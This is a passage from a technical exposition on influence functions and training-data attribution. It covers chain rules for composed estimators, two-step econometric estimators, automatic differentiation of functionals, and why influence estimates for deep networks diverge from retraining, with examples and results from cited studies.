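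Now let the inner map be $t\mapsto(t,t^2)$, whose derivative at $t=0$ is $(1,0)$. The composition is 0 at $t=0$ and 1 for every other $t$, so its difference quotient $1/t$ is unbounded as $t\to0$, whereas the chain rule would give a derivative of 0. In the notation of the proof, $d_t=(1,t)$. This approaches the direction $(1,0)$, along which $g$ is always 0, but for every $t\neq0$ the point $t\,d_t$ lies on the parabola. Coretto's Lean proof establishes both parts of the counterexample, that the Gateaux derivative is 0 and that no Hadamard derivative exists.

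One might object that the function is discontinuous and that nobody would train such a model. Continuity does not solve the problem, though. The function

$$\tilde g(x,y)=\frac{x^3y}{x^4+y^2},\qquad \tilde g(0,0)=0,$$

is continuous, and all its directional derivatives at the origin are 0. Along the same curve it equals $t/2$, so the composition has a perfectly good derivative of $1/2$ where the chain rule predicts 0. This is arguably the worse failure for attribution, because nothing jumps and the calculation returns a plausible number.

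The continuous example fails because its slope is unbounded near the origin. At the point $(x,0)$, the slope in the $y$ direction is $1/x$. Suppose instead that $U$ never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. Replacing $h_t$ with $h$ then changes the difference quotient by at most $K\|h_t-h\|$, which goes to zero. For such maps, Gateaux differentiability (with a linear derivative) implies Hadamard differentiability.

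The chain rule also holds if the derivative varies continuously near the point, because the functional is then Fréchet differentiable. Training can therefore be called smooth if a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the result and in its derivative. A later stage must meet the same condition for changes in its input. If every stage is smooth in this sense, the stages' derivatives multiply.

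### Two stages with separate data

Suppose the first stage computes $\gamma=S(P_1)$ from a distribution $P_1$, and the second computes $\theta=U(\gamma,P_2)$ from $\gamma$ and its own data $P_2$. To find the influence of a first-stage point $z$, mix a little of $\delta_z$ into $P_1$ and leave $P_2$ alone. The chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{IF}_1(z)=\frac{\partial U}{\partial\gamma}(\gamma,P_2)\;\mathrm{IF}(z;S,P_1).$$

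The second factor is the ordinary influence function of the first stage, and the first factor is the sensitivity of the second stage to its input. For a second-stage point, mix $\delta_z$ into $P_2$ and hold $\gamma$ fixed:

$$\mathrm{IF}_2(z)=\frac{d}{dt}\,U\big(\gamma,(1-t)P_2+t\,\delta_z\big)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

*Partial Influence Functions* (Pires and Branco, 2002) introduced that name, by analogy with partial derivatives, for influence functions of estimators that depend on more than one sample. The data-weight derivative is the influence divided by the number of examples in the relevant stage, which can differ greatly between the two stages. An influence of 5 gives a derivative of 0.005 in a stage with 1,000 examples and 0.000005 in a stage with a million.

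If both datasets change at once, their effects add to first order. *A few calculus rules for chain differentials* (Clark, Houssineau and Delande, 2015) proves this when the partial derivatives exist near the point and are continuous there. The same sum applies when one dataset feeds both stages. *Asymptotic properties of false discovery rate controlling procedures under independence* (2008) treats a functional $T(F)=U(F,A(F))$, where $A$ computes a number from the data and $U$ uses both that number and the data. Its derivative is a direct term plus a term that passes through $A$. A document that appears in both stages of a pipeline likewise has two influences, which may have opposite signs.

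### Two-step estimators

Econometricians have composed influence functions in this way for decades. In Newey and McFadden's *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (1994), the first-step estimate $\gamma$ solves the equation "average of $m(z,\gamma)$ equals zero", and the second-step estimate $\theta$ solves "average of $g(z,\theta,\gamma)$ equals zero". When both steps minimize a loss, $m$ and $g$ are the gradients of the two losses. Let $M$ be the average derivative of $m$ in $\gamma$, and let $G_\theta$ and $G_\gamma$ be the average derivatives of $g$ in its two arguments. Differentiating the second equation with respect to $\gamma$ gives $G_\theta\,\partial\theta/\partial\gamma+G_\gamma=0$, and therefore

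$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\gamma}=-G_\theta^{-1}G_\gamma.$$

The first step has influence function $-M^{-1}m(z)$, by the same derivation as for any minimum. The influence of a first-step point on the final estimate is the product:

$$\mathrm{IF}_1(z)=G_\theta^{-1}\,G_\gamma\,M^{-1}\,m(z).$$

The formula reads from right to left. The point adds $m(z)$ to the first estimating equation, $M^{-1}$ converts that term into a shift of $\gamma$, $G_\gamma$ converts the shift into a change in the second equation, and $G_\theta^{-1}$ converts that change into a shift of $\theta$. Each stage has its own inverse Hessian. Unlike with pooled data, changes in the second-stage data cannot alter the first estimate, because the first equation does not contain $\theta$.

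A standard example is Heckman's estimator for wages, which are observable only for people who work. The first step uses data on everyone to estimate how the chance of working depends on personal characteristics. The second step fits a wage regression to workers only, with an added term that corrects for who chose to work. Someone without a job contributes nothing directly to the second step, because $g(z)=0$, but can still influence the estimated wage equation through $G_\gamma$.

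If $G_\gamma=0$, the first-stage data have no first-order influence on $\theta$. Newey and McFadden show that, under regularity conditions, this happens exactly when the second step would converge to the right answer even if the first-step estimate were wrong. In the wage example, it happens when the true coefficient of the correction term is zero. It also happens when the first stage supplies only a starting point and the second stage reaches the same minimum from anywhere nearby, which matters for fine-tuning. Newey and McFadden wanted to calculate standard errors, which are generally wrong if one treats the first-step estimate as known. In the wage example, ignoring the first step makes the standard errors too small. They note that the method extends to more than two steps by adding equations to the system.

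Statisticians who study robustness use the same composition to see how the effects of bad data spread. Zhelonkin, Genton and Ronchetti (2012), in *On the robustness of two-stage estimators*, derive a general two-stage influence function and conclude that an estimator is robust only if both stages have bounded influence. They tested this on two-stage least squares, which first predicts an explanatory variable from another variable, the instrument, and then regresses the outcome on the prediction. They drew 200 samples of 200 observations and replaced about 1% of the observations with one fixed outlier. The true coefficient was 1, and without outliers the average error in the estimate was 0.004. Contaminating the explanatory variable raised the error to 0.24, and contaminating the instrument raised it to 0.27. With robust methods in both stages, the errors were 0.01 and −0.03, respectively.

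Making only the first stage robust was not enough when the instrument had outliers. A robust first stage protects the estimated parameters from outliers, but the prediction for an outlying observation still enters the second regression as an outlier. A data point can therefore influence a later stage both through the earlier stage's parameters and through the transformed data that stage passes on.

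### A valid chain rule with a large error

The chain rule can be valid and still give an inaccurate estimate of the effect of removing a data point. Suppose the first stage returns the mean $m$ of 1, 2, 3 and 6, which is 3, and the second returns $12/m$, which is 4. Both maps are smooth at these values, so the chain rule applies. The influence of the 6 on the mean is $6-3=3$, and the derivative of $12/m$ is $-12/m^2=-4/3$, so the influence of the 6 on the final result is $-4$. Removing one of four points corresponds to $t=-1/3$, so the predicted change is $+1.33$. The mean actually falls to 2 and the result rises to 6, a change of $+2$.

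| Point removed | Change in the mean | Predicted change in result | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | −0.89 | −0.73 |
| 2 | +0.33 | −0.44 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.00 | +1.33 | +2.00 |

The chain rule gives the exact derivative of the composition. Since the mean is linear in $t$, all of the error comes from the curvature of $12/m$, and it grows roughly with the square of the change in the mean. For the 6, the full expansion is $\tfrac43\,(1+\tfrac13+\tfrac19+\dots)=2$, and the chain rule gives only the first term, $\tfrac43$.

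In general, an earlier stage contributes errors too. The second derivative of a composition, which is a special case of the higher-order chain rule that Clark and colleagues prove, has two parts:

$$(U\circ S)''(h,h)=U''\big(S'(h),S'(h)\big)+U'\big(S''(h,h)\big).$$

The first part comes from the curvature of the second stage and grows with the square of the first-order change that reaches it. The second part is the curvature of the first stage, scaled by the second stage's sensitivity. A very sensitive second stage can therefore turn a negligible error in the first stage into a large one, although the two parts may partly cancel.

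Changes to separate datasets also interact. Suppose the 12 in the example is the mean of a second dataset, 10 and 14. Removing the 14 lowers the result by 0.67, exactly as its partial influence predicts, because the second stage is linear in its own data. Removing both the 6 and the 14 gives $10/2=5$, an actual change of $+1$. The two partial influences add up to $+0.67$, and the actual changes from removing each point alone add up to $+1.33$. Neither sum equals the actual change from removing both, because the effect of removing the 14 depends on the value of $m$ from the first stage.

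### Differentiating functionals automatically

If every part of a calculation satisfies the conditions of a chain rule, a computer can assemble the influence function from the parts. *Simplifying debiased inference via automatic differentiation and probabilistic programming* (Luedtke, 2024) introduces dimple, a system that does this for statistical quantities. The user writes a few lines of code that define a quantity, such as the share of variance that a set of variables explains, and the system returns an estimate and a confidence interval. To do so, it computes the efficient influence function, which is the influence function of the quantity itself when the statistical model puts no restrictions on the distribution. Statisticians previously had to derive the efficient influence function by hand for each new problem or approximate it with small finite changes, which requires choosing the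 step size carefully.

Dimple represents a quantity as a sequence of simple operations, or primitives. The $j$-th primitive computes

$$h_j=\theta_j(P,\text{earlier results}),$$

so each one may use the data distribution $P$ directly, the output of earlier primitives, or both. The list includes conditional means and variances, densities, inner products, and the solutions of some optimization problems.

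Since a primitive can depend on the distribution in two ways, Luedtke introduces a condition called total pathwise differentiability. Let $P_\epsilon$ be a smooth path of distributions that starts at $P$, and let $s$ be its score, the initial rate of change of the log density. Let $u_\epsilon$ be a path of inputs that starts at $u$ and moves in direction $v$, up to an error that is small compared with $\epsilon$. The condition requires a continuous linear map $\dot\theta$ such that, for all such pairs of paths,

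$$\theta(P_\epsilon,u_\epsilon)=\theta(P,u)+\epsilon\,\dot\theta(s,v)+o(\epsilon),$$

where $o(\epsilon)$ is a remainder that vanishes faster than $\epsilon$. The input path can bend, provided it settles into a direction, just as $d_t$ does in the proof of the chain rule. Accordingly, the condition implies Hadamard differentiability in the input $u$. Luedtke proves that if every primitive meets it at the relevant values, the whole quantity has an efficient influence function and the algorithm computes it.

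The algorithm works backwards, like backpropagation in neural networks. It starts with the number 1 at the final result. At each primitive, it uses the transposed derivative to split the incoming signal into two parts. One part goes directly to the data and is added to a running total, and the other goes to the earlier results that the primitive used. After the last step, the running total is the influence function. The backward order makes sense because the input, a whole distribution, can have infinitely many dimensions, while the output is often a single number.

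Luedtke's worked example is the explained share of variance,

$$R^2=1-\frac{E[(Y-\mu(X))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad \mu(x)=E[Y\mid X=x],$$

which takes eight primitives. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance of $Y$ and $v$ for the mean squared error in the numerator, the algorithm returns

$$\mathrm{IF}(x,y)=\frac{v\,\big[(y-E[Y])^2-\sigma^2\big]}{\sigma^4}-\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2-v}{\sigma^2}.$$

The first term comes through the variance and the second through the mean squared error. The data also determine the regression function $\mu$, but the signal that reaches this primitive is zero because $\mu$ minimizes the mean squared error, so a small change in $\mu$ has no first-order effect on that error. The same thing happens in a two-step estimator when $G_\gamma=0$.

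In Luedtke's simulations with at least 1,000 observations, the confidence intervals had close to their intended coverage and were almost as narrow as theory allows. Other statisticians have applied the system's chain rule by hand. For instance, *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) writes its measure as a composition of six maps and checks the condition for each. *Automated Efficient Estimation using Monte Carlo Efficient Influence Functions* (Agrawal, Witty and colleagues, 2024) automates the task differently, by approximating the efficient influence function with random sampling.

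In Luedtke's modular system, once someone proves that a primitive is differentiable, anyone can reuse it. Chain-rule attribution through a training pipeline would require such a proof for each primitive in the pipeline. Luedtke's list of primitives includes the solution of an optimization problem with finitely many parameters, under suitable conditions, but not a neural network whose training stopped before it reached a minimum.

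## Many minima, flat directions and unfinished training

The implicit derivative, $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)$, is the rate at which a minimum of the training loss moves as one example gains weight. To predict from it what retraining would do to a deep network, one has to assume four things:

- training reached a minimum of the loss;
- the minimum is isolated, so no equally good parameters lie right beside it;
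- the Hessian there is invertible;
- retraining on slightly different data leads back to the same minimum, slightly shifted.

A regularized logistic regression trained to convergence satisfies all four. A deep network usually violates all of them.

### Several minima

Influence functions do not require a convex loss, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the belief that they do a common misconception. The implicit function theorem concerns only the solution near the trained parameters. If all the curvatures there are positive, that solution remains a local minimum under small changes in the data weights, and the formula gives how it moves, whatever the shape of the loss elsewhere.

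For example, the loss $L(\theta)=\tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2$ has two minima, at $-1$ and $1$, and the curvature at each is 2. If we add an example with loss $\theta$ and weight $s$, the formula predicts that both minima move at the rate $-\tfrac12$ with respect to $s$. For $s=0.1$, the predicted positions are $-1.05$ and $0.95$, and the true positions are $-1.047$ and $0.946$.

The formula cannot predict which minimum training will reach. If the first run ended at 1 and the retrained one ends near $-1$, the parameter changes by about $-2$, some forty times the predicted shift of $-0.05$. The right-hand minimum also disappears once $s$ exceeds about 0.385, and training that starts there moves to the other one. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, call such a jump a "basin hop" and point out that it cannot be predicted from local gradients.

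### Flat directions

Suppose a model predicts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the sum $a+b$ of two parameters, under squared error. Every pair with $a+b=4$ minimizes the error. The error has curvature 4 along the direction $(1,1)$ and 0 along $(1,-1)$, so its Hessian has no inverse.

The pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the nonzero curvatures, fixes the problem in this case. Every example's gradient points along $(1,1)$, so no example moves the parameters in the flat direction, and the pseudo-inverse gives the correct rate of change for $a+b$. A measurement that depended on $a$ alone would have no definite derivative unless one also specified how training arrives at a particular pair.

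Deep networks have exact flat directions of this kind. In many architectures, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. Many other directions are nearly flat, and these are harder to deal with because their curvatures are tiny but not zero. The attribution method TRAK replaces the Hessian with a covariance matrix of the model's features. Li and colleagues examined this matrix for an 18-layer image classifier and found that its largest eigenvalue was more than 100,000 times its smallest. Inverting such a matrix gives the most weight to the directions about which the data provide the least information.

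### Unfinished training

Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, either to save computation or to avoid overfitting. The average gradient is then not zero, and some curvatures may be negative. Suppose a model outputs $\theta^2$, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss has a minimum at $\theta=1$, but if training stops at $\theta=0.5$, the gradient is $-0.75$ and the curvature is $-0.5$. Extra weight on the example moves $\theta$ up towards 1, but the influence function formula divides by the negative curvature and predicts a move down.

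Negative curvature can appear even after training has converged. Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, so they settle at a minimum of the loss plus the penalty. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the Hessian of the loss alone generally still has negative eigenvalues at that point, and that publications seldom mention this.

### Returning to the same minimum

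Retraining a network without one of its training examples can start from the original initial parameters (a cold start) or from the trained ones (a warm start). Both reach the same parameters if the loss is convex and the minimum is isolated, but in general they do not.

Suppose only one training example depends on the parameter $b$, with loss $(b-3)^2$, and $b$ starts at 0. Training moves it to 3. If the example is then removed, retraining from a cold start leaves $b$ at 0 because no remaining loss depends on it, while a warm start leaves it at 3. The derivative with respect to the example's weight is zero, since the best value of $b$ is 3 for any positive weight. The formula therefore agrees with the warm start but misses the entire change from 3 to 0 under the cold start. A network with more parameters than training examples has many such directions.

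### Experiments on fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much these violations matter in practice. They removed one training example at a time, retrained from a warm start, and compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss for networks of increasing size.

Their smallest network had one hidden layer of five units and classified iris flowers from four measurements, so they could compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse.

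For image classifiers, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest predicted influence on it. The rank correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
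| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, larger networks had lower correlations and weight decay always helped. On CIFAR-10, weight decay helped LeNet and ResNet50 but not VGG13 or ResNet18. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 removals, which gives a sampling error of about 0.16 when the true value is zero. Differences between neighbouring rows therefore mean little, but the difference between the smallest and largest networks is unlikely to be noise alone. The results also depended on the choice of images. For a test image of median loss, the correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09. In the small CNN, predictions were much less accurate for training images of low influence.

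Basu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they chose. They doubted the retraining as much as the formula. When they trained the original network for two more passes over the full dataset, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. Continued training alone could therefore change the loss much more than removing one photograph would.

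*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth, so the trends Basu and colleagues reported may be partly noise between runs. However, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters. This was a milder test, because fitting the last layer with the usual classification loss is a convex problem when the earlier layers are fixed.

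The two groups agree about larger networks. Epifano and colleagues found a high correlation between predicted and actual changes for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and a sharp drop for larger networks. They suspect that the testing method partly explains the drop. On MNIST the test loss fluctuated during retraining, which suggests that the network was leaving its original minimum. They also show two sets of predictions that have the same rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual changes, although one set is close to those changes and the other is far from them.

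### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

In practice, researchers rarely invert the Hessian itself. They usually start with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the Hessian that can produce negative curvature. Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the network's outputs on example $i$, let $J_i$ be the matrix of their derivatives in the parameters, and let $H_{y,i}$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in the outputs. Then

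$$H = G + \frac1n\sum_i\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial y_{ik}}\,\nabla^2_\theta\, y_{ik}, \qquad G=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top H_{y,i}J_i.$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ contains the curvature of the loss in the outputs, and the other term contains the curvature of the outputs in the parameters. That term is zero if the outputs are linear in the parameters, or if the network fits every example as well as possible. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. In the example with output $\theta^2$, the Gauss-Newton curvature at $\theta=0.5$ is $1$ instead of $-0.5$, so the formula predicts a move in the right direction.

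$G$ can still have zero eigenvalues, so researchers add damping, a small positive number $\lambda$, to every curvature. A direction of curvature $\sigma$ then counts with weight $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ instead of $1/\sigma$. With $\lambda=0.001$, a direction of curvature 1 is almost unaffected, a direction of curvature 0.001 counts half as much as before, and one of curvature 0.00001 counts about a hundredth as much. The influence of an example on a measurement becomes

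$$-\nabla\phi(\theta)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta).$$

If $\lambda$ is very large, the curvature no longer matters, and this expression is just the negative dot product of the two gradients, divided by $\lambda$.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The damped formula looks like a rough substitute for the original. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, show that it is the exact derivative of something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. The PBRF is the solution, as a function of $\epsilon$, of

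$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(y_i(\theta),y_i(\theta^s)\big)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

Positive $\epsilon$ gives the example $z$ more weight, and $\epsilon=-1/n$ corresponds to removing it. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence of the loss:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

The Bregman divergence measures how far the loss at the new output $y$ lies above the tangent drawn at the old output $y^s$. For squared error it is $(y-y^s)^2$, which does not depend on the label. The first term of the PBRF objective penalizes any change in the network's predictions on its training data, and the last term penalizes changes in the parameters.

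At $\epsilon=0$ both penalties are zero at $\theta^s$ and nowhere negative, so $\theta^s$ is a minimum. The matrix of second derivatives there is exactly $G+\lambda I$, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is not an approximation here, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out. Since $G+\lambda I$ is invertible, the conditions of the implicit function theorem hold, and the derivative of the PBRF is $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta^s)$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a way to define influence without the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

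Retraining and the PBRF give different answers for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 if training stops at $\theta=3$, short of the mean of 4. Removing the 3 and continuing training moves $\theta$ to 4.33, a change of 1.33. Only 0.33 of that comes from the removal, because continued training on all four numbers would have moved $\theta$ to 4. The PBRF gives a change of zero, because the model at $\theta=3$ already fits the removed number perfectly. It excludes the effect of the extra training but also misses the 0.33 caused by the removal.

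Bae and colleagues divide the discrepancy between the formula and cold-start retraining into five parts by changing one thing at a time. The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained parameters instead of the initial ones. The proximity gap comes from adding the penalty on parameter changes. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the Bregman term, which completes the PBRF. The linearization error comes from replacing the PBRF with its first-order approximation, and the solver error comes from inverting the matrix only approximately.

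They measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data, for networks ranging from small perceptrons to a two-layer transformer. The three gaps dominated throughout. In most networks, the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. In the transformer, which trained for only ten passes over its data, the non-convergence gap was the largest. For networks trained on MNIST, the influence estimates had these rank correlations with the changes in test loss under each procedure:

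| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates track the PBRF, with Pearson correlations between 0.81 and 0.99, but not retraining. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the usual one, and that the PBRF can replace retraining as the standard for judging them. They argue that tasks such as finding mislabelled examples do not require exact predictions of retraining.

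This settles whether the derivative is computed accurately, but not whether it predicts the effect of removing data, because deleting a text and retraining does not hold the network's other predictions in place. However, the low correlations with retraining are only weak evidence that the derivative fails to predict this effect. Each experiment removed only 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and the effect of a single removal is small compared with the noise of training.

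Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced every gap and error. Removing more examples sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with network depth.

### EK-FAC

Even the Gauss-Newton matrix is too large to store for a modern network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of $G$ alone has $10^{12}$ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), originally a method for faster training, makes use of the simple form of a layer's gradient. If $a$ is the input to the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss in the layer's outputs, the gradient in the weights is the product $\delta a^\top$. K-FAC treats $a$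 and $\delta$ as statistically independent and ignores interactions between layers. The block for one layer then becomes

$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx E[aa^\top]\otimes E[\delta\delta^\top],$$

where $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. For the usual losses, this expression estimates the Gauss-Newton matrix if the labels used to compute $\delta$ are drawn from the model's own predictions. The two factors have only a million entries each. Their eigenvectors combine into eigenvectors of the whole block, which makes the inverse cheap.

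The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps these eigenvectors but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the average squared gradient in that direction. This gives the best approximation of any matrix with the same eigenvectors. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply the damped formula to language models with billions of parameters.

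These approximations can get the scale badly wrong even when the ranking is good. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct the scale without retraining the model. They multiply a gradient by the Hessian and then by the approximate inverse, which should give back the original gradient. If the result is consistently too large or too small, they rescale the inverse. They found this step necessary for EK-FAC's predicted changes to look reasonable.

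### Does better curvature give better attribution?

If the damped formula describes something other than retraining, computing it more accurately might not help. *Under the Influence* also tests the crudest option, replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, and cites recent work suggesting that this is less harmful than one might expect. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) raises the possibility that attribution tolerates some errors in the curvature but is very sensitive to others, and it favours more accurate curvature.

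Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested this with an algorithm called ASTRA. The standard alternative to EK-FAC finds the vector $v=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\phi$ by repeated correction:

$$v_{k+1}=v_k-\alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)v_k-\nabla\phi\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. The iteration eventually reaches the exact answer but is slow in directions of low curvature. Starting from zero with $\alpha=1$ and negligible damping, 100 steps complete more than 99.9% of the solution in a direction of curvature 0.1, but only 9.5% in a direction of curvature 0.001. Stopping after $J$ steps therefore has roughly the same effect as adding damping of $1/(\alpha J)$, whether or not the user intended it.

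ASTRA multiplies each correction by the EK-FAC inverse, which speeds up convergence in the slow directions. With suitable settings, its first step gives the EK-FAC answer and later steps improve on it. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, whereas the plain iteration can take thousands.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods using the linear datamodeling score (LDS), retraining several times on each of 100 random halves of every dataset. The tasks included regression on tabular data, image classification, and language modeling with GPT-2, a small model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. In most settings, ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC, reaching about 0.5 with one model and often 0.6 when attributions were averaged over several independently trained models. ASTRA gained most on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.6 with averaging and EK-FAC scored 0.25. EK-FAC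 needs additional assumptions for convolutional layers, which may explain the gap.

They then restricted the solution to directions whose curvature exceeded various thresholds, from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-5}$. Leaving out the low-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. Scores also kept rising after the high-curvature directions had converged, as the solution improved in the flatter ones. So although nearly flat directions make the inverse unstable, they contain information that attribution needs, and heavy damping discards it. The improvement from averaging over models suggests that relying on a single minimum is a second source of error, which a more accurate inverse cannot remove.

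These scores are much better than you would expect from the single-removal correlations of Basu and colleagues and Bae and colleagues, partly because noise affects the LDS less than it affects tests that remove one example at a time.

### Predicting a distribution of trained models

If training can end at many different minima, one option is to treat the trained parameters as a random draw and ask how their distribution changes when an example is removed, rather than where a single minimum moves. Mlodozeniec and colleagues take this approach, called distributional attribution. Influence can then mean the change in a measurement's average or variance, or the Wasserstein distance between its distributions with and without the example. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

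To estimate such a change, one trains many models with different seeds and shifts each by its predicted response to removing the example. The shifted models are used in place of models retrained without the example. The shift can be computed with the influence function or by differentiating through each training run.

This view helps explain the poor results for single removals. In a small network trained to predict the strength of concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects in individual runs. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. The derivatives had predicted a real effect that was hidden by noise between runs. The researchers differentiated through the training runs in this experiment, so the result does not show that the implicit derivative would do equally well.

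Which data appear important also depends on what is measured. Across random subsets of the data, the top tenth by effect on the mean shared about half its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance, but only 8% to 11% with the top tenth by effect on the variance. In an MNIST classifier, influence functions identified images whose removal made the results of different runs more alike. But in a broader comparison, only differentiation through the training run predicted changes in variance well.

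Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects the two kinds of derivative without assuming convexity. Suppose stochastic gradient descent uses suitably shrinking step sizes and converges to a local minimum, which may have flat directions. Suppose also that:

- the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions;
- the nonzero curvatures stay above some positive bound;
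- training that starts near the minima converges to them fast enough.

Then, with probability 1, the derivative through the training run approaches

$$-H^{+}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)+r,$$

where $H^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse and $r$ is some vector along the flat directions. The first term is the classical formula. The vector $r$ can depend on the entire history of the run, and the formula cannot recover it. If training converges to a saddle point instead, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, one would expect the derivative to grow without limit.

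In a test on the concrete data, the two derivatives' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The measurement's gradient lay almost entirely outside the flat directions, so $r$ made little difference. The theorem justifies using the implicit derivative after long training in place of the one that takes more computation. It does not cover runs that stop early, and even when the two derivatives agree, both may fail to predict the effect of removing a large amount of training data.

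A second theorem models the trained parameters as draws from a Boltzmann distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-\beta L(\theta)}$. A larger $\beta$ concentrates more of the probability where the loss is lowest. In the limit of large $\beta$, the influence function gives the small shift of each draw that brings the original distribution closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the one with changed data weights. The theorem assumes that the example's loss is the same at all the global minima. Otherwise, changing the example's weight can make one minimum more likely than another, which moving each minimum slightly does not capture.

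### Covariance in place of the inverse Hessian

The Boltzmann distribution also leads to an influence formula that contains no Hessian. If an example receives extra weight $s$, the density becomes proportional to $e^{-\beta(L(\theta)+s\,\ell(z;\theta))}$. Differentiating the average measurement at $s=0$ gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}E[\phi(\theta)]\Big|_{s=0}=-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(\theta),\ell(z;\theta)\big).$$

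This is called a Bayesian influence function because a Bayesian posterior over parameters has the same form. To estimate it, one draws many parameter vectors, records the measurement and the example's loss for each, and computes their covariance. If the test loss tends to be low when the example's loss is low, extra weight on the example lowers the test loss.

Near a minimum with positive curvatures, the distribution is approximately normal with covariance matrix $(\beta H)^{-1}$. Replacing $\phi$ and $\ell$ with their linear approximations turns the formula into the classical result, $-\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell$. The covariance of $\phi$ and $\ell$ is still defined when the Hessian $H$ is singular, as long as the draws stay within a bounded region.

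The size of that region matters. In the earlier example with minima at $-1$ and $1$, take $\beta=100$ and measure $\theta$ itself. Draws confined to the neighbourhood of one minimum have a variance of about $1/200$, which gives an influence of $-\tfrac12$, as before. Half the draws from the whole distribution fall around each minimum, so their variance is about 1 and the influence is about $-100$. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. An extra weight of 0.01 moves each minimum by 0.005 and reduces the probability of the right-hand one from 50% to 12%. The covariance over nearby parameters describes how one trained model would shift, while the covariance over all parameters also includes the chance that training ends near a different minimum.

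For a large network, only the local version is practical. Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$ to the loss keeps the draws near the trained parameters. In the normal approximation, this replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$, so choosing the size of the neighbourhood amounts to choosing the damping. The method avoids inverting a matrix, but sampling requires computation and introduces noise. The samples represent retrained networks only to the extent that training behaves like a draw from this distribution.

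## Differentiating through the training run

The implicit derivative describes how a minimum of the loss moves when the data weights change, so it is of limited use for a network that never reached a minimum. The final parameters still came from a known sequence of updates, each a function of the current parameters and the data weights. Differentiating through that sequence gives the unrolled derivative.

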